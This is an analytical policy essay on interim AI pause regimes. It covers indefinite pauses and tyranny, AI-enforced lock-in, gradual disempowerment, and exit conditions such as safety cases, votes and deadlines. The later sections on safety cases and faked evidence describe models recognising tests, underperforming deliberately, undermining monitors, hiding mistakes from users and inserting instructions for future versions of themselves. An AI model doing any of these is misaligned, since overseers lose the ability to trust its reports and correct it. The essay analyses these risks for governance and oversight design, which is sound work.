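Carlsmith warns advocates of restraint against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before they lift the limits. In the worked example, the launch risk would take about 28 years to fall to 0.1 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe each year, there would be a 25 per cent chance that one had happened by then.

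## Could the regime become a tyranny, or people lose control within it?

A regime that waits for proof of safety may never end. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued this in the 2023 debate for which Belrose wrote her essay. He doubts that anyone could prove within decades, or perhaps centuries, that an AI is not hiding its intentions. The overhang would also grow in the meantime, so the longer governments kept the limits, the more afraid they might become to lift them.

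Barnett calls a pause indefinite if legal restrictions delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world that left developers alone, and have no fixed, predictable end date. The restrictions need not last forever. He put the chance of such a pause at 10 to 50 per cent. MIRI's treaty would qualify if it lasted as long as its designers plan. Plan A comes close, since it delays superintelligence by about ten years and ends only when researchers have solved alignment.

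Governments could also end up with an indefinite pause that nobody had proposed. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power. Building nuclear plants is still legal in the United States, but capacity has been nearly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

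### Why enforcement would have to tighten

Barnett argues that a long pause leads to tyranny because countries would be tempted to break it. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to get rid of tax havens, because a country that cuts its taxes attracts capital from all the others. The reward for breaking an AI pause would be much larger, and Barnett thinks a country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He expects that only a strong global authority, probably a world government, could prevent this for long, and that creating one might mean war with the countries that refused to join.

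The authority's job would then get harder every year. Barnett uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that training a human-level AI should eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI's treaty would allow runs of up to that size. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, seven to ten years of progress would cancel the increase. Better methods lower the cost even faster. Barnett cites an estimate that they halved the compute needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months.

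Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today. Only large companies and governments can pay that, so inspectors have few places to watch. If the cost fell to $1 million, many thousands of organisations could afford it, and at $10,000, hundreds of millions of people could. The table applies Barnett's rates, with chip prices halving every two and a half years.

| Speed of progress in chips and methods | Years until the cost is $1 million | Years until it is $10,000 |
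|---|---|---|
| Barnett's rates | 6 | 10 |
| Half as fast | 12 | 19 |
| A quarter as fast | 23 | 38 |

If the regime controlled the chip factories and kept chip prices from falling, better methods alone would bring the cost down to $10,000 in about 12 years. Much of that progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so the authority would have to police what researchers tell one another. To show where this could lead, Barnett cites Bostrom's imaginary "freedom tag", a device everyone has to wear around the neck. Software analyses the sound and video it records, and officers investigate anything suspicious.

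Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He adds that the damage could outlast the pause, just as communist rule still shapes political attitudes in eastern Germany. Like Hanson, he fears that over centuries people might come to see stagnation as natural, and he thinks they might then never build advanced AI.

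The argument is much stronger against a long halt than a short one. If a regime halved the speed of progress, the cost in the example would reach $10,000 after 19 years, well after Plan A is meant to finish. At that point, a 40-year halt to wait for genetically enhanced researchers would still have two decades to go. Barnett's examples of lasting moratoria include bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, neither of which has required a police state. But few people expect to get rich by cloning humans, so these bans are much easier to enforce than a ban on AI would be.

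### Would governments choose tyranny over breakdown?

Belrose opposes a pause because she thinks governments are unlikely ever to agree on a global pause that would work, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. She counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself.

One commenter replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule to keep it. On this view, the pause would fail without producing a tyranny, and most of its benefit would come from the years before it failed. Another commenter objected that a moratorium need not cover everything, since governments could permit each kind of system that experts showed to be safe, much as a ban on nuclear tests allows research on power stations.

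The first reply is convincing about the early years, when a government could leave, but less so once a global authority has its own inspectors and police and might not let anyone leave. Barnett considers a world government more plausible than the commenter does, because human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales. He grants that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is too abstract to justify a police state.

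So the disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. If permanent tyranny is as bad as an AI catastrophe, a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent is worth having as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent could accept at most 3 points of added tyranny risk, even if the pause removed all risk of catastrophe. Both calculations leave out the chance that AI leads to tyranny if nobody pauses.

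### Institutions that do not wear out

Dictatorships have ended partly because they depended on people. Rulers die, their successors want something else, and soldiers refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of change.

To keep the same goals for a very long time, an institution would first need a lasting record of them. A written constitution leaves room for interpretation, but an AI that fully understood the founders' intentions could rule on cases they never considered. The institution could store exact copies of this AI in many places and use them to correct any copy that had changed. AI systems that do not age could then do the governing and enforcing, while the stored copies checked their loyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military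 powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years or longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* also describes aligning an AGI with a constitution and giving it the power to enforce the text, and calls mechanisms of this kind fairly likely within our lifetimes.

Such long periods are conceivable because copies of an AI can correct one another. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and at the end of the year the majority corrects the rest. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With nine, this would happen about once in 80 million years. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A flaw that was in the AI from the start would be in every copy, and the checks would preserve it.

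The mechanism works equally well for good and bad goals. An AI enforcer could protect an interim regime from a reckless president, or a dictator from everyone else. But durability helps a bad regime more than a good one, because a good interim regime has to last only until its work is done. The table compares a good regime that needs 20 years with a tyranny that has the same yearly chance of falling.

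| Yearly chance that the regime falls | Chance that a good regime lasts 20 years | Average life of a tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 33 years |
| 1% | 82% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 years |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 100,000 years |

Reducing the yearly risk of collapse from 3 to 1 per cent greatly improves a good regime's chance of finishing. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent adds only about two percentage points to that chance, but would make a tyranny last a hundred times as long on average. Designers should therefore stop well short of the most durable institution they could build.

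### Who would gain power under Plan A?

Plan A has no world government or AI enforcer, but critics still think it would give governments too much power. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts that its authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but calls their proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism" that violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which AI advances without major restrictions and nothing goes seriously wrong. He adds that free countries accepted harsher restrictions during the Covid pandemic. These replies work only if superintelligence is fairly close, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose the plan.

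1a3orn objects that in the AI Futures Project's scenario, people do nearly everything through AI, and nearly all AI runs in data centres where governments could physically read the traffic. The plan does include "zero data retention", under which a company keeps no record of what its customers ask. By 1a3orn's account, the plan fully guarantees this for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about a millionth of the total. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion would have none. People could not avoid monitoring by running new advanced models on their own machines, because the plan bans the release of those models' weights.

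The guarantee would also be easy to drop. China could punish the United States for exceeding a limit on compute, but it would have no reason to punish the American government for reading Americans' conversations.

One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would be even worse in a race, and that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with far more private use. That concession means governments could make the plan considerably more private without giving up its main purpose. Another participant argued that governments can already, in theory, read conversations with any model that runs on large servers. European governments would not want their neighbours to read state secrets, so they might audit one another's data centres, which could also protect private customers. 1a3orn doubts that governments would offer this protection to foreigners.

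A participant in the same discussion raised a harder problem. The people carrying out any plan that avoids concentrating power could change only that part and keep the power for themselves, and the participant asked why they wouldn't. The United States and China might restrain each other, but they could also agree to drop the privacy rules in both countries. The reply was that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one global dictator. That is true, but it shows only that the plan could limit the damage.

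Kokotajlo argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that Plan A would make tyranny less likely than a secret race would. In a secret race, a few companies would eventually control huge numbers of superintelligent AIs. They could destroy their competitors, and would have a pressing reason to do so before the others caught up. Under Plan A, several countries would have comparable developers, so no single leader could overpower the rest. The published training records might also show whether a president had ordered a company to train its AI to obey him in a constitutional crisis.

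Kokotajlo adds several safeguards. Honest AI advisers could help voters notice that they were losing power. The two governments could ban AI designed to be extraordinarily persuasive. Instead of collecting personal data, the police could send in a program that answered one lawful question, such as whether the data's owner was a terrorist, and then deleted itself. He admits that some of these tools could be used badly. For example, voters would benefit if politicians had to take lie detector tests, but a dictator could use the same tests to find disloyal officials.

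When the interviewer asked whether all this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said it was not enough. He claims that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans that keep developing AI, not that it would be less concentrated than today.

Published training records don't show how people use a finished model. A chief executive could openly train an AI to follow instructions, then privately use it to plan a coup. In addition to transparency and wide sharing, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* therefore recommends monitoring how AI companies use their own systems and restricting access to models that will obey any instruction. Evidence of a plot is also useful only if courts, legislators or soldiers can act on it. Friedman considers China poorly suited to placing credible limits on the Communist Party's discretion, so this protection might be weakest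 in China, one of the deal's two founding members.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distinguishes pause buttons that also shut down their owner's AI from those that don't. Under mutually assured compute destruction, a country that shut down its rival's data centres would lose its own too. A button that spared its owner would be far more useful to a would-be dictator. Buterin also thinks many opponents of Plan A overlook how much superintelligence itself would concentrate power. Plan A seems less likely than a race to superintelligence to produce a dictator. It is much more doubtful that Plan A is safer than a halt in this respect, because a halt would not create millions of expert-level AIs for a dictator to command.

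### Losing influence without a tyrant

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP.

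If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. Workers who are easy to replace gain nothing by striking, and people without wages have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has little financial reason to listen to its citizens. Even the worst governments of the past needed people and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic needs, but a state run by machines might not have that limit.

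Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and investors prefer AI workers, which can be copied. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers rely on AI sooner. The economy, politics and culture also affect one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. No AI has to rebel for this to happen, and aligning each AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent it.

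*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but have less and less influence over the economy. For example, people might receive 30 per cent of output as a dividend that grows by 50 per cent a year while output doubles every year. After seven years, they would have 17 times as much income, but their share of output would have fallen to 4 per cent.

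Gradual disempowerment could still happen under an interim regime. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, which an interim regime is supposed to interrupt. But these scenarios require only AI that can replace people in nearly every job, not superintelligence. Plan A would let AI reach that level and then keep it there, with 8 per cent of Americans in paid work. This would protect people from a superintelligence but give gradual disempowerment several years to develop. A halt at a much lower level of capability would avoid most of this.

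Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments have less incentive to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". Citizens under Plan A would still have votes, money and AI advisers. Judging by countries that live on oil revenue, these may be enough to protect them if good institutions come first. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies pay generous benefits but allow little political choice.

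The regime might also be able to slow gradual disempowerment in a way an ordinary market could not. A company that keeps people in charge is at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't have to do the same. The countries in Plan A's Consortium could require every large company and government department to leave certain decisions to people. This would slow economic growth somewhat. It would also give regulators authority over much more than chips, so measures against gradual disempowerment can increase the risk of tyranny.

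### Four protections and what they cost

Limiting the regulator's mandate addresses the risk of tyranny. The treaty would, for example, let inspectors count chips and examine training runs, but not read customers' conversations or investigate political opponents. It would also need a procedure for settling disputes about those powers, and 1a3orn says Plan A lacks one. A limited mandate would not stop people from gradually losing influence, and might prevent the regulator from responding. It would also make the regime less durable, because better algorithms would create dangers that the original powers did not cover. The members would then have to agree on new powers or let the limits on AI become ineffective.

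An expiry date also helps guard against tyranny, since officials would need fresh consent to keep their powers. But every renewal gives opponents another chance to end the regime. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, a regime with five-year terms has a 73 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. With two-year terms, the chance is 39 per cent. An expiry date doesn't guarantee an ending either, as Germany's three-month moratorium shows, and a government that already controlled the police could ignore it. Expiry dates would be more useful against gradual disempowerment if they applied to the powers that governments hand over to AI systems. If officials had to take those decisions back every few years, some people would have to remain able to make them. That would be less efficient, but it need not weaken the limits on AI development.

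Sharing enforcement among several governments makes it harder for one of them to abuse it, but also harder to use it properly. Suppose three governments run the system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it and a separate 10 per cent chance of blocking necessary action.

| Governments that must agree | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |
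| Any two | 3% | 3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring agreement between any two of the three members looks best, but the United States and China would each fear being outvoted if the other won over the third. The figures also assume that each government goes wrong independently of the others, so they do not cover a deal among all three to divide power. Shared enforcement does little against gradual disempowerment, because the governments involved might all come to depend less on their citizens at the same time.

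A guaranteed income would help address gradual disempowerment by keeping people out of poverty and letting their spending influence what companies produce, but it would not preserve their share of economic power unless it grew as fast as the economy. It could also make tyranny easier, since a government could threaten to withhold the money from its critics. Unlike the other protections, it would probably make the regime more durable, because voters would not want to lose their payments, but they might also resist changing a regime that had become harmful. Giving people shares in AI companies and data centres would make the income harder to take away, but it would also give them a strong reason to oppose destroying the chips if another country broke the deal.

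## Who would end the interim period, and on what test?

An exit condition is the test that a regime has to meet before governments relax or end it. It could be an expiry date, evidence that more capable AI would be safe, a vote, or a promise to negotiate new terms by a deadline. Any of these can end a regime too early or keep it going forever.

| Exit condition | Who decides | How the regime ends too early | How it never ends |
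|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The founders, in advance | The date arrives before researchers have solved alignment | Governments keep renewing the limits |
| Safety test | Whoever judges the evidence | A dangerous system passes | Nobody can meet the standard |
| Political vote | Voters or legislators | People want the benefits and discount the risk | Some group with a veto always refuses |
| Renegotiation by a deadline | The parties | Talks fail and the limits lapse | Talks fail and the old limits continue |

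### Dates and deadlines

A fixed date is easy to understand, but whoever sets it has to guess how fast research will go. In the simple model of launch risk, the best wait ranged from 4 to 20 years when only the yearly loss from waiting changed.

A known end date can also weaken an agreement before that date arrives. Suppose the two states each gain 3 a year by cooperating, but if one cheats, it gains 5 that year and both get 1 a year afterwards. In the last year, cheating brings 5 instead of 3 and there is no later year to punish it in, so both states expect to cheat then and get 1 each. A state with two years left therefore compares 3 + 1 with 5 + 1, and cheats a year earlier. The same reasoning applies to every year before that. Real governments are rarely so consistent, but one that expects a race to start on a known day has good reason to stockpile chips for it.

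A deadline for new terms avoids part of this problem if the parties expect another agreement to follow, as Intelsat's members did. Much then depends on which rule applies by default if the talks fail. A party that wants to race can stall until the deadline if the limits then lapse, while one that gains from delay can stall for as long as it likes if the limits stay in force.

### Ending MIRI's halt

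MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they leave the details open to debate. They suggest requiring a years-long record of solved alignment problems, a globally monitored project, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power before ending the treaty.

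None of these conditions has a defined threshold, and a "years-long" record could mean three years or thirty. The record would also come from fairly weak systems, because the treaty forbids training strong ones. That ban also makes the monitored project an odd condition, because the project could hardly do frontier work until the limits had changed. The treaty lets its technical body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, so a halt might end through a series of exceptions rather than a single decision.

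Because the Executive Council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely, and each new member would add another veto. If each member had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to relax the limits, two members would agree 64 per cent of the time and five only 33 per cent. The consensus rule therefore makes a hasty exit by agreement unlikely, but it does not stop a frustrated member from withdrawing.

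### From the conditional pause to the safety case

During the 2023 debate over a six-month pause, some people who opposed a blanket ban proposed a *conditional pause* instead. Developers could continue until standard tests showed that a system was approaching a dangerous ability, with some margin for error. They would then have to stop until they showed sufficient evidence that the named risk would not arise. One possible trigger was a model that could do, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the tasks involved in replicating itself without help.

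The case for this design was that researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause, and that more people would support a rule aimed only at dangerous systems. The design also gives developers a definite question to answer. But the test covers only risks that someone has thought to name, and companies can game a complicated rule more easily than a simple one.

Developers now apply the idea through *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. A developer who cites a good test score must also explain why it supports the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

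On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, they cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main supports for the argument:

- *Alignment training.* Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should check the training data for chances to do so.
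- *Containment.* They should repeatedly attack their own secure environments, using versions of the model in training, to find gaps before the model does.
- *Monitoring.* Live systems should detect misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a serious limitation for an exit test, which has to judge a system more capable than any before it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks carrying them out in full would be a very large improvement.

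OpenAI has already used conditional pauses on itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August the company kept its largest planned run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI wrote at the time that safety and alignment work had priority for the move to more secure systems, which is sensible when that work has to supply the evidence for resuming. By November the company required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Such reviews can have consequences, since GPT-6.1 Astra's release failed over deception and unauthorised actions. But OpenAI still sets the standard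 and judges whether it has met it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed something closer to an exit condition for the whole industry. Under the proposal, reported on 1 December in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each one. The limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

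The proposal is to use *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and governments could not base a treaty on such scores until they had a way to check them.

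### Evidence that an AI could fake

A model that behaves well during a test may be aligned, or may have recognised the test. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for dangerous models in 2024, it assumed that developers could not rule out that a model was able to underperform deliberately on capability tests or undermine its monitors. Some of the behaviour involved has since appeared. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models had hidden mistakes from users or inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI cautioned that these individual cases do not show how common the problem is.

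Faking can make a test much less reliable. Suppose that half of the systems developers submit are aligned, and that an aligned system passes 95 per cent of the time and a misaligned one 5 per cent. A system that passes then has a 95 per cent chance of being aligned. If half of the misaligned systems recognise the test and behave exactly as an aligned system would, that chance falls to 66 per cent. Repeating the test hardly helps, because the same systems will fake it again. A second pass raises the chance only to 67 per cent, and further passes would not raise it above that.

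Researchers therefore need evidence that a system can't fake. In Plan A, they would deliberately build some misaligned models under tight containment and observe them. They could also use such models to test their detection methods. But even if the methods caught all 30 models in a test, they could plausibly still miss as many as 10 per cent of such models in general, and a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch than one made misaligned on purpose.

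OpenAI's guidelines suggest tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stopping if this happens too often. They also recommend hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to make that reasoning look innocent. These precautions are useful, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI itself has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this kind of evidence may be weakest for the systems whose approval would end the regime.

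### What a vote can settle

Experts can estimate the risk of a launch, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. OpenAI has accepted this in principle. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports its position that any move to fully self-improving AI must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Altman and Brockman likewise say that society should decide how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand.

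A vote also suits the wider aim of deciding what kind of future people want, since no laboratory test could show whether society had, say, the features of a viatopia. But voters can't determine whether a system is aligned. They might approve a dangerous one because they hoped it would find cures, or reject a safe one because they distrusted its makers.

Requiring a safety test as well as a vote makes an interim regime less likely to end too early but more likely to last too long. If experts had a 20 per cent chance of approving an exit in any year, and only their approval were needed, the regime would have an 89 per cent chance of ending within ten years. If voters also had to agree, and had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing each year, that chance would fall to 65 per cent.

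### Plan A's handover

Plan A ends in two steps. Astral Codex Ten explains that around 2040, governments become very certain that their expert-level AIs are fully aligned and give them the "sovereignty layer" of government, which is final authority over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer", so a president would still make ordinary decisions. But if somebody seized power and tried to start a nuclear war, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

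Superintelligence comes later and must meet a stricter test, because a method that provably works for AI at the level of top experts may not work for something far more capable. In the story, the second step soon follows the first, though Alexander says this is only for narrative flow.

Giving an expert-level AI control of the missiles would remove many of the dangers of waiting, but it might be as hard to reverse as launching a superintelligence. People could not easily take the missiles back if the AI refused. Even if expert-level AI is easier to align, governments would need nearly as much confidence before giving it that power as before launching a superintelligence. They could reduce the danger by letting the AI block a launch but never order one. A bad system could then undermine nuclear deterrence but could not start a war by itself.

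80,000 Hours notes that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if researchers don't solve alignment. Governments would then have to keep maintaining the deal, without the handover that was meant to relieve them of that job.

### Gains from delay and talks without end

Some parties benefit while the limits last. A country that is behind can catch up, and a company whose products are already at the capability ceiling need not worry that a rival will release better ones. A government with a covert project may gain the most, because each extra year gives it more time to use its hidden chips. All of these parties can present their interest in keeping the limits as caution.

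A government might believe a rival's safety case and still withhold consent to win concessions. Suppose the rival loses 10 for each year of delay, the government loses 2, and the government can hold out for three years. The rival should be willing to concede up to 30 to end the wait, while the government would lose only 6 by holding out. If objections are this profitable, they are weak evidence about whether the system is safe. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by settling the division of chips and income when they sign the original deal.

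A covert project may be catching up while talks on restarting AI development go on. *AI 2040* estimates that a project hidden in 2030 would reach superintelligence in about 2044. If the talks began in 2038 and had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year, they would have a 74 per cent chance of succeeding in the six years left. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be only 47 per cent. If progress depended much less on chips, and the hidden project needed about four years, it would have finished before the talks began.

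The same fear can push a government to leave the agreement too early. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Nobody can prove that no covert project exists, so a government that wants to leave can always cite the risk of one.

### One dispute under four tests

Two countries can follow the same rule for the optimal wait in good faith and still disagree about when to launch. Suppose Country A declares its safety case sufficient and Country B disagrees. A puts the risk of catastrophe from a launch at 3 per cent, and B puts it at 15. Both think each further year of research would cut the remaining launch risk by a fifth, and that each year of waiting adds 1 percentage point of other risk. Under the rule, A should launch now, because another year would cut the launch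 risk by only 0.6 points. B should wait about five more years, because the first year would cut the launch risk by 3 points and the yearly cut would not fall below 1 point until the sixth.

With a *fixed date* ten years after the start, the dispute changes nothing for two years. A can then launch even if B is right, unless B persuades A to extend the limits or threatens A's data centres. If the founders had chosen 20 years, A would have to wait about seven years longer than even B thinks necessary.

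The result of a *safety test* depends on who judges it. Under MIRI's draft, B's veto keeps the limits in place. Under Plan A's looser approval rule, A's own regulator can give approval, and B must decide whether a 15 per cent risk justifies destroying A's new data centres and losing its own. The countries could make progress by agreeing on evidence that would change their minds. B's inspectors might, for example, plant misaligned models and see whether A's methods detect them. If A missed several, it should raise its estimate of the risk, and if it found them all, B should lower its own. If B refused to name any such evidence, that would suggest it had other reasons to object. A would have to reveal some of its methods, however, and may be unwilling to do so.

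A *political vote* requires deciding whose votes count. If country A's voters approve ending the interim period and country B's refuse, letting each country decide exposes B's people to a risk they rejected, while requiring both to approve gives B its veto again. If the countries are the United States and China, counting everyone together would give China about four-fifths of the votes, which the US government would not accept. China also has no competitive national elections in which people could express their view.

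With *renegotiation by a deadline* at year ten, the default if talks fail determines who has to make concessions. If the limits lapse, A can wait, and B has to offer something for more time. If the limits continue, the positions are reversed. A default between the two might let the capability ceiling rise by one small step, at a site both countries monitor, while talks continue. A would get some progress, and both would learn from a stronger system. But they would first have to agree on a step too small to be dangerous, and B, whose estimate of the risk is five times A's, would probably want a much smaller step than A would.
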